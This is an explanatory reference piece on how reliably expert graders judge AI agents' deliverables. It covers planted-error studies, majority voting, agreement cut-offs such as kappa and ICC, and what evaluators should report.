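Some evaluators pay graders to agree. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), essay graders were told they would be more likely to get a bonus if their scores were similar to other graders' scores. This was meant to make the scores consistent, but a grader who looked up a claim and found it false could hurt their chances of the bonus by marking the essay down if the others had missed the error.

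### How appearance affects grades

GDPval's win rates differ greatly by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 14% for plain text, 45% for Excel files, 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint. The article says layout and visual design probably influenced the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work, so they may be harder for AI.

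Comparing two models partly avoids this difficulty, because harder tasks should lower both models' scores. GPT-5 was eight points ahead of Claude on plain text but nine points behind on Excel files. This fits the finding that Claude did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. However, The Decoder describes the file types as the formats the models submitted. If so, the two models' plain-text results may cover different tasks, and may include some where a model typed an answer instead of producing the file. The figures also don't show that graders overrated Claude, since a client may reasonably prefer a spreadsheet that is easier to read.

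An experiment at Boston Consulting Group offers clearer evidence because it measured correctness separately. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 373 consultants worked on a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. Graders scored how coherent the recommendations were.

| Consultants' help | Correct answers | Average grade for coherence |
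|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% | 7.33 |

The less accurate a group of consultants was, the higher its average grade, so anyone who used these grades to choose a group would have chosen the least accurate one. The graders weren't necessarily mistaken, since a wrong recommendation can be coherent, and the averages don't show how they scored the wrong answers.

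Polish may also discourage criticism. In a test by the software company Atlassian (*AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*), reviewers spent 62% more time on drafts that AI had polished, but were 2.5 times as likely to rate them as highly finalised and 18% less willing to give feedback.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers report. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. *The Peer Review Process* describes an earlier test in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight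 errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

The *BMJ* reviewers who approved a paper often overlooked its faults. One planted error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Two reviewers who recommend a paper may therefore agree only because neither saw the problem.

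People find more errors in a spreadsheet when they are specifically looking for them, but they still miss many. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment in which accountants and business students found 56% of planted errors on average, with the accountants only slightly ahead. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 business students searched a one-page spreadsheet for eight errors and found about half. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers, so giving graders the original file may not be enough. Panko also found no evidence that checking whether a spreadsheet looks reasonable catches even the most serious errors.

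Doctors did worse with messages that AI had drafted for patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors checked 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. In one, the AI had missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. The researchers suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant.

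When individual graders usually miss an error, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it. We calculated the last two columns of the table for this reference, assuming that people miss errors independently and that all the errors in a document are equally hard to find.

| Document | Reviewers | Errors one person found | Errors a majority of three would find | Errors at least one of three would find |
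|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers (Schroter and colleagues) | 607 journal reviewers | 31% | 23% | 67% |
| AI drafts to patients (Medical Economics) | 20 doctors | 35% at most | 28% at most | 73% at most |
| One-page spreadsheet (Galletta and colleagues) | 113 business students | About 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Spreadsheet (Panko) | 60 undergraduates | 63% | 69% | 95% |

The last row comes from *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), which also measured how many errors groups actually find. After searching alone, the students met in groups of three. The groups found 83% of the errors, well short of 95%, probably because some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find. Meeting turned up no new errors. The groups only pooled their members' earlier findings, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

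Evaluators should handle checkable faults differently from opinions. If one grader notices that a spreadsheet leaves out salaries and two don't, the spreadsheet is still wrong. Each grader can independently list the faults they find, and the evaluator can have someone check every listed fault before anyone gives a final grade. This check is needed because the combined list will also include every grader's false alarms.

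Human checking can work well. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The article also says that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because reviewers have to notice that something is missing.

AI can help find faults, but it may have the same trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), eight versions of an AI judge compared faulty medical notes with correct ones. They ranked the correct note higher 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when information was missing.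 Guessing would give 50%. An AI might therefore find the formula that leaves out salaries, but not notice that the heat-pump report lacks installers' prices.

Real documents contain many such faults. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 60 published papers about AI. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or more than four per paper. They considered 86 of those substantive.

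No published study seems to have planted errors in agents' deliverables to test a benchmark's graders, although it would be simple to do. An evaluator could take sound spreadsheets, break one formula in each and mix them in with the others being graded. With 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points (calculated for this reference).

### Comparing grades with outcomes

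Evaluators can also check grades against what users later do with the work. Software offers some of the best evidence because each project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, or "merge", into its code. Many coding benchmarks instead rely on automatic tests, which are about as reliable as a grader can be because they give nearly the same verdict every time.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, compared maintainers' reviews with test results. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests, but METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of those that pass. The maintainers could earn a bonus if their peers considered their reviews high quality, which gave them a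 reason to look for faults that others miss. A bonus for matching other reviewers' scores would not have done so.

That estimate already allows for inconsistency among maintainers. METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides the AI's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Because the sample was small, the true acceptance rate for human-written changes could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the AI's adjusted rate between 43% and 63% (calculated for this reference). The reviews were also hypothetical, and the maintainers couldn't run the tests. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

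Judging by the maintainers' reasons, the tests missed two kinds of problem. Some changes were plainly faulty because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but fell short of the maintainers' standards because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Many of the disputes about the human-written changes were probably over standards too, since the maintainers rejected about a third of these changes but judged them on average to be 90% of the way to acceptable.

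Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, try to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, had maintainers write the criteria for their own projects and mark which failures would block a merge. In June 2026 the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Software and AI graders apply the criteria, so the scores are only predictions of what the maintainers would decide.

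In science, researchers can compare reviewers' scores with later citations. Cortes and Lawrence did so seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment. Scores didn't correlate with citations among the accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. But accepted papers mostly have high scores, and this narrow range would weaken any correlation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since they depend partly on how fashionable a topic is.

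Graders for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't know whether a paying client would accept an agent's work. The closest evidence comes from doctors who used AI drafts in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that evaluators often rated AI replies equal to or better than clinicians' own. But in live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves.

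### When disagreement is worth keeping

Disagreement between experts can contain useful information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argue this about people who label data for AI systems in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They reject the assumptions that every example has one correct label and that disagreement is a sign of bad work, since people may also disagree because an example is ambiguous or the categories don't fit it. In such cases, detailed instructions can raise agreement by ruling out reasonable interpretations. Barbara Plank argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that researchers who treat all such variation as noise ignore genuine differences of opinion and cases with several plausible answers.

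Experts who grade agents' work can hold different standards without any of them being wrong. One FrontierCode task is to add a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and an older method for the rest. The output is the same as if it had used the new function throughout, but the first line could be separated from the rest if someone later changes where the new function sends its text. The project's maintainer counts this as a reason to block Claude's code, but another maintainer might accept it.

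The manufacturer can't tell from the average grade of 6.3 that the heat-pump report leaves out installers' prices, and training the graders to agree could stop the sales director from pointing out the omission.

The usual reply is that the manufacturer can't act on three opinions at once and still has to decide whether to open the office, just as a maintainer has to merge or reject a change. Respecting every standard also makes careless grades hard to dismiss, because any grader can claim to have a different standard.

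This justifies reaching one decision, but not making the graders agree first. The manufacturer can keep the separate grades and apply the standard that fits its situation. If it has no contacts in Poland, it needs installers' prices and should follow the sales director's grade. If it has already signed contracts with installers, the consultant's grade is more relevant. FrontierCode similarly lets each project's maintainer set the standard for that project. A benchmark with many kinds of users could publish a score for each standard. If 70% of an agent's reports satisfy consultants and 40% satisfy sales directors, those two figures are more useful than an average of 55%.

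### Telling a missed fault from a different standard

It is easiest to start with the experts' written reasons. If the consultant explains the 8 without mentioning that the sales figures predate the change in subsidies, the consultant may have missed this. If the consultant writes that the figures are old but the market has hardly changed, the consultant has noticed the fault and weighs it differently from the analyst.

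When the reasons don't show whether the consultant missed the fault or has a different standard, the evaluator can point out the fault and ask for a new grade. A drop from 8 to 6 suggests the consultant probably missed it, while an unchanged 8 probably reflects a different standard. The evaluator shouldn't say who raised the point or what grade that person gave, because graders may follow a colleague's opinion, as some of the grant reviewers seemed to do.

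Even then, a changed grade doesn't prove the point was right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts on teaching videos could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's judgements, some of which contained planted errors. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI was correct and 21% when it was wrong. Graders should therefore be able to check the fact themselves, for instance by opening the page that gives the date of the sales figures. The evaluator could also show some graders a true but trivial fact, to see how often they change a grade just because they were asked to reconsider.

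For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Leon Weber-Genzel, Plank and colleagues asked people to label pairs of sentences and explain each label, then judge whether their own and other people's explanations were valid. The researchers counted a label as an error if the person who gave it no longer accepted their own explanation, and as legitimate variation if they stood by it.

If graders grade the same work again after some weeks, we can separate their stable standards from momentary variation. In the study of faces described earlier, about 37% of the variance in students' ratings of dominance was shared taste, 25% was each student's own stable taste, and 38% was momentary variation (calculated for this reference). But a stable standard isn't necessarily legitimate, since a grader who never checks formulas will give the faulty profit forecast an 8 every time.

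All of these checks start from a disagreement, so they won't find faults that every grader missed. To find those, an evaluator has to pay someone to thoroughly check a random sample of the deliverables that passed unanimously. Rebuilding 20 GDPval deliverables would take about 135 hours. If none of the 20 had a serious fault, up to 14% of the unanimous passes could still have one, with 95% confidence (calculated for this reference).

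## How much agreement is enough?

How much agreement is enough depends on what the grades are meant to show. Graders who barely agree can still show which of two agents is better if they grade enough work. But a reported pass rate can be three times too high even when graders agree 90% of the time. Researchers usually compare graders' agreement with a conventional cut-off, but most of these cut-offs have little to do with what the grades are used for.

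### Where the cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the best-known labels for kappa, which run from "slight" (up to 0.20) to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). They wanted consistent wording for discussing one example, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In that example, two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Of 149 patients in Winnipeg, one neurologist considered 84 certain cases and the other 44, and they chose the same class for 43%. Kappa is 0.21 (calculated for this reference), which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

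Cicchetti (2017), in *Choice of Agreement Statistics*, rates an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as excellent. He takes these boundaries from guidelines in his earlier work and doesn't derive them. For raw agreement with partial credit for near misses, he rates anything below 70% as poor and anything above 90% as excellent. Koo and Li are stricter about the ICC, rating it poor below 0.50 and excellent only above 0.90. *Intraclass Correlation & Multivariate Analysis* reproduces their scale and says the literature has no known standard of acceptability.

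Klaus Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 cut-off to a comment in his 1980 textbook that correlations between two variables tend to be insignificant when the reliability of the data is below that level. According to ATLAS.ti's software guide, *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, he later advised treating an alpha of 0.80 as reliable in most cases, rejecting anything below 0.667, and setting stricter limits if the results could endanger someone's life.

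In his textbook *Psychometric Theory* (1978), Jum Nunnally bases the cut-off on how the scores will be used. He accepts a reliability of 0.70 in early research and 0.80 in most basic research, where he considers further improvement often wasted effort. For important decisions about individual people, he sets a minimum of 0.90 and prefers 0.95, because even at 0.90 the typical error in a person's score is almost a third of the standard deviation of all the scores.

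The table applies four of these schemes to the results described earlier for the physicians in HealthBench, the experts in PRBench, and the two trained graders who scored explanations of poems.

| Scheme | HealthBench, 0.37 | PRBench, 0.59 | Explanations of poems, 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Fair | Moderate | Substantial |
| Cicchetti | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
| Koo and Li | Poor | Moderate | Good |
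| Krippendorff | Reject | Reject | Tolerable |

The schemes differ partly because they were made for different coefficients, but researchers often apply them interchangeably. Whether agreement is corrected for chance matters even more. The Remote Labor Index's raw agreement of 94.4% is excellent by Cicchetti's bands, but its estimated kappa of 0.14 to 0.36 would be poor on his scale for the ICC.

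*Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* makes the more useful point that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. People use grades of agents' work to support at least four kinds of claim, and each needs something different from the graders. (The worked examples below were calculated for this reference and assume that graders make independent errors unless stated otherwise.)

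### "Agent A is better than agent B"

An evaluation can support this claim even when graders often disagree. Suppose A's work is really better than B's on 65% of projects, and each grader picks the better one 70% of the time. A will win 56% of comparisons. Two graders will agree on only 58% of projects, and kappa will be 0.15, which is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale. Yet 540 projects with one grader each are enough for an 80% chance of confirming A's lead. With perfect graders, about 85 projects would be enough, so the disagreement makes the evaluation more expensive but doesn't change the winner.

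Now suppose that B's work looks better than it is. Graders still pick the better work 90% of the time when it is B's, but only 60% when it is A's. A now wins 42.5% of comparisons, so the evaluation ranks the wrong agent first. Yet agreement rises to 62.5%, and kappa to 0.23. A reader who required a kappa of at least 0.20 would accept this evaluation and reject the earlier one, which ranked the agents correctly.

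Reidsma and Carletta found a similar problem when they simulated people labelling data to train an AI system. If the simulated labellers made random errors, the system learned to ignore those errors, even when kappa was low. If they overused one label, the system learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high because the test data overused the same label. When the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.80. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that researchers should examine what form disagreement takes instead of relying on a single threshold.

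For a claim about two agents, the statistics that matter are therefore one agent's lead over the other and the standard error of that lead. If the same graders score both agents on many projects, the graders' severity and random errors have little effect on the lead, but a preference for one agent's style still biases it if most graders share that preference. Dividing the graders into groups won't reveal the bias, because each group will have the same preference. The evaluator needs someone to check a sample of each agent's wins thoroughly, for example by recalculating the spreadsheets.

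### "The agent passes 2% of tasks"

A pass rate depends on where graders set the standard, so grader severity no longer cancels out. The important measures are how often graders pass unacceptable work and how often they fail acceptable work.

Suppose that 20 of an agent's 1,000 deliverables are truly acceptable. A grader passes 80% of the acceptable ones and 5% of the unacceptable ones. That makes 16 correct passes and 49 false ones. The grader therefore reports a pass rate of 6.5%, and three-quarters of the passes are false. Two such graders would agree on 90% of the deliverables, with a kappa of 0.18.

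With three graders and a majority vote, an acceptable deliverable passes if at least two of them pass it:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The same calculation with 0.05 gives an unacceptable deliverable a 0.7% chance of passing. The panel passes about 18 acceptable deliverables and 7 unacceptable ones. Its reported pass rate of 2.5% is close to the true rate, but 28% of the deliverables it passes are still unacceptable.

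| Truly acceptable | One grader reports | False share of those passes | Majority of three reports | False share of those passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 75% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% | 9.6% | 7% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 13% | 27.4% | 2% |

The same graders become much more dependable as agents improve, provided that bad work doesn't also become harder to recognise. False passes and false fails offset each other in the overall pass rate. For a single grader with these error rates, they cancel out exactly when 20% of the work is acceptable. The grader's pass rate is too high if less than 20% is acceptable and too low if more is.

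When passes are rare, auditing every pass takes little work and removes most of the error. In the example, an auditor would examine only 25 of the 1,000 deliverables and could spend hours on each. If the auditor rejected six of the seven false passes and kept all the correct ones, the pass rate would be 1.9%. But an audit of passes can't recover the two acceptable deliverables that the panel failed, and if the auditor were no more accurate than the graders, the reported rate would drop to 1.5%. The Remote Labor Index therefore needed its sample of 50 regraded projects as well as its audit of every pass.

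Mazeika and colleagues had a further reason to audit, because a single false pass by any agent makes a project count as automated in another figure they publish. This figure, called autoflation, is how much the cost of completing all the projects would fall if each went to the cheapest agent or person able to do it. If each of six agents has a 0.7% chance of a false pass on a project that none of them can do, about 4% of such projects will appear to be automated.

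Voting helps much less if graders make the same mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the unacceptable deliverables have a fault that every grader misses, but each grader still passes 5% of unacceptable work overall, as before. The majority now passes 4.0% of deliverables instead of 2.5%, and 55% of those passes are false. Adding graders can't remove the false passes caused by faults that every grader misses. Kappa rises from 0.18 to 0.48, because graders who miss the same faults agree more often.

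*Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning* (Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier, 2023) notes that reliability measures can't detect shared errors of this kind. An auditor should therefore use a different method from the graders, such as opening the 3D model if the graders looked only at the picture.

### "The agent matches professionals"

When graders compare agents' work with professionals' work, an agent equals the professionals if it wins as often as a second professional would against the first, which may not be 50% of the time. To measure that rate, an evaluator can have other professionals do the same tasks, mix their deliverables with the agents', and have graders compare both with the first professionals' work.

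If two equally good professionals do the same tasks and a tenth of comparisons are ties, the second will win 45% of the time, or 55% if ties count as wins. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval counts ties as wins, so it should then be compared with 55%. However, GDPval's reference work came from professionals who had based the tasks on their own jobs. A typical professional new to the tasks might win or tie only 40% of the time, in which case Claude would already have done better.

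The control matters just as much when graders decide whether work is acceptable. On the Remote Labor Index, a second competent freelancer probably wouldn't match the first one's work on every project. If second freelancers passed on 70% of projects, an agent that passed on 15.8% would have reached 23% of the human rate. METR's adjustment for human-written code changes, described earlier, was such a control.

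Random errors also make this claim easier to support, though they make it harder to show that one agent beats another. A grader who can't tell good work from bad will choose the agent's work about half the time, which looks like equality. If an agent's work is better than a professional's on 20% of tasks, and graders identify the better work 75% of the time, the agent's win rate will be 35%. With less careful graders, its win rate would move closer to 50% even if its work stayed the same.

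To detect careless grading, the evaluator needs some pairs in which one deliverable is known to be worse, such as a trainee's work against an experienced professional's. If graders prefer the experienced professional's work only 55% of the time, their verdicts can't show that an agent has caught up with professionals. Comparing two professionals' work won't expose the problem, because careless graders would split evenly there too.

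The evaluator should also decide in advance how large a shortfall would matter. A difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the sample was small. At the GDPval costs given earlier, a second deliverable for each of 60 tasks, with three graders each, would cost about $37,000. With the variances from the earlier example, the win rate would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points. That is enough to show that an agent with a win rate of 15% is far behind, but not that one with 47% has caught up.

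### "This deliverable is fit to use"

The manufacturer has only one heat-pump report, so grading errors cannot average out over other tasks. A panel's severity also counts fully as error, because a strict panel might reject a report that a lenient one would accept. The relevant statistic is therefore the panel's reliability for absolute agreement, and Nunnally's minimum of 0.90 for decisions about individuals is a sensible starting point. High-stakes professional examinations commonly aim for 0.90 too.

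If quality and grading errors follow bell curves and half of all reports are good enough, even a panel with a reliability of 0.90 will wrongly pass or fail about 10% of reports. The error rate is 15% at a reliability of 0.80, 20% for three graders who each have a reliability of 0.40, and 28% for one such grader. Most of the errors involve reports close to the pass mark, so a clearly excellent or useless report needs fewer graders.

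How sure the manufacturer needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. It should act on the report if

probability that the report is sound > loss / (loss + gain)

where the loss is what it would cost to act on a bad report and the gain is what it would be worth to act on a good one. If the loss is nine times the gain, the manufacturer needs to be more than 90% sure.

The number of graders who need to agree depends on how often the agent's work is acceptable. With the graders from the pass-rate example and an agent whose work is acceptable 2% of the time, a deliverable that one grader passes has a 25% chance of being acceptable. The chance rises to 84% if two graders pass it and 99% if three do. For an agent whose work is acceptable 30% of the time, one pass gives an 87% chance and two give 99%.

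These figures fall sharply if graders tend to miss the same faults. If 2% of the unacceptable work has hidden faults that every grader misses, a deliverable from the weaker agent that passes all three graders has only a 34% chance of being acceptable. A manufacturer that wants to be 90% sure would then do better to pay one person to check the deliverable's sources and redo its calculations than to ask a fourth expert for an overall opinion.

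### What to report

Readers can judge whether the agreement is high enough for their own decision only if evaluators publish more than one headline figure. A useful account of expert grading would include:

- The grader pool, with the number of people, their professions and experience, and how many deliverables each of them graded. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, advises having enough graders to reflect the variety of people who will rely on the results, and warns that two may be too few.
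- How the evaluators selected and trained the graders, with the full instructions. Krippendorff warns that thorough but undocumented training raises agreement without showing that anyone else could reproduce the grades.
- The number of graders per deliverable, and whether some of them saw only disputed work. For comparisons between agents, the Remote Labor Index used two graders and added a third to break ties. If two graders agree on 90 of 100 pass/fail verdicts and a third grades the other ten, agreement over all pairs of grades drops from 90% to 83%, although nobody has become less consistent.
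- Every raw grade, with a code for the grader, as recorded before any discussion. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient suits their purpose and see who was strict.
- Agreement corrected for chance, with a confidence interval. To calculate one, evaluators can repeatedly draw random samples of the deliverables, keeping all the grades of each deliverable together. Mazeika and colleagues did this with projects for their Elo scores, but they give the 94.4% without an interval.
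- The treatment of ties and disputes. An agent with 30% wins and 20% ties has a win rate of 30%, 40% or 50%, depending on whether ties count as nothing, half a win or a win. Evaluators shouldn't simply drop disputed deliverables, because that leaves only the easy ones. In Oschatz and colleagues' simulation, labels from a single person or a majority vote produced better training data than keeping only the texts on which everyone agreed.
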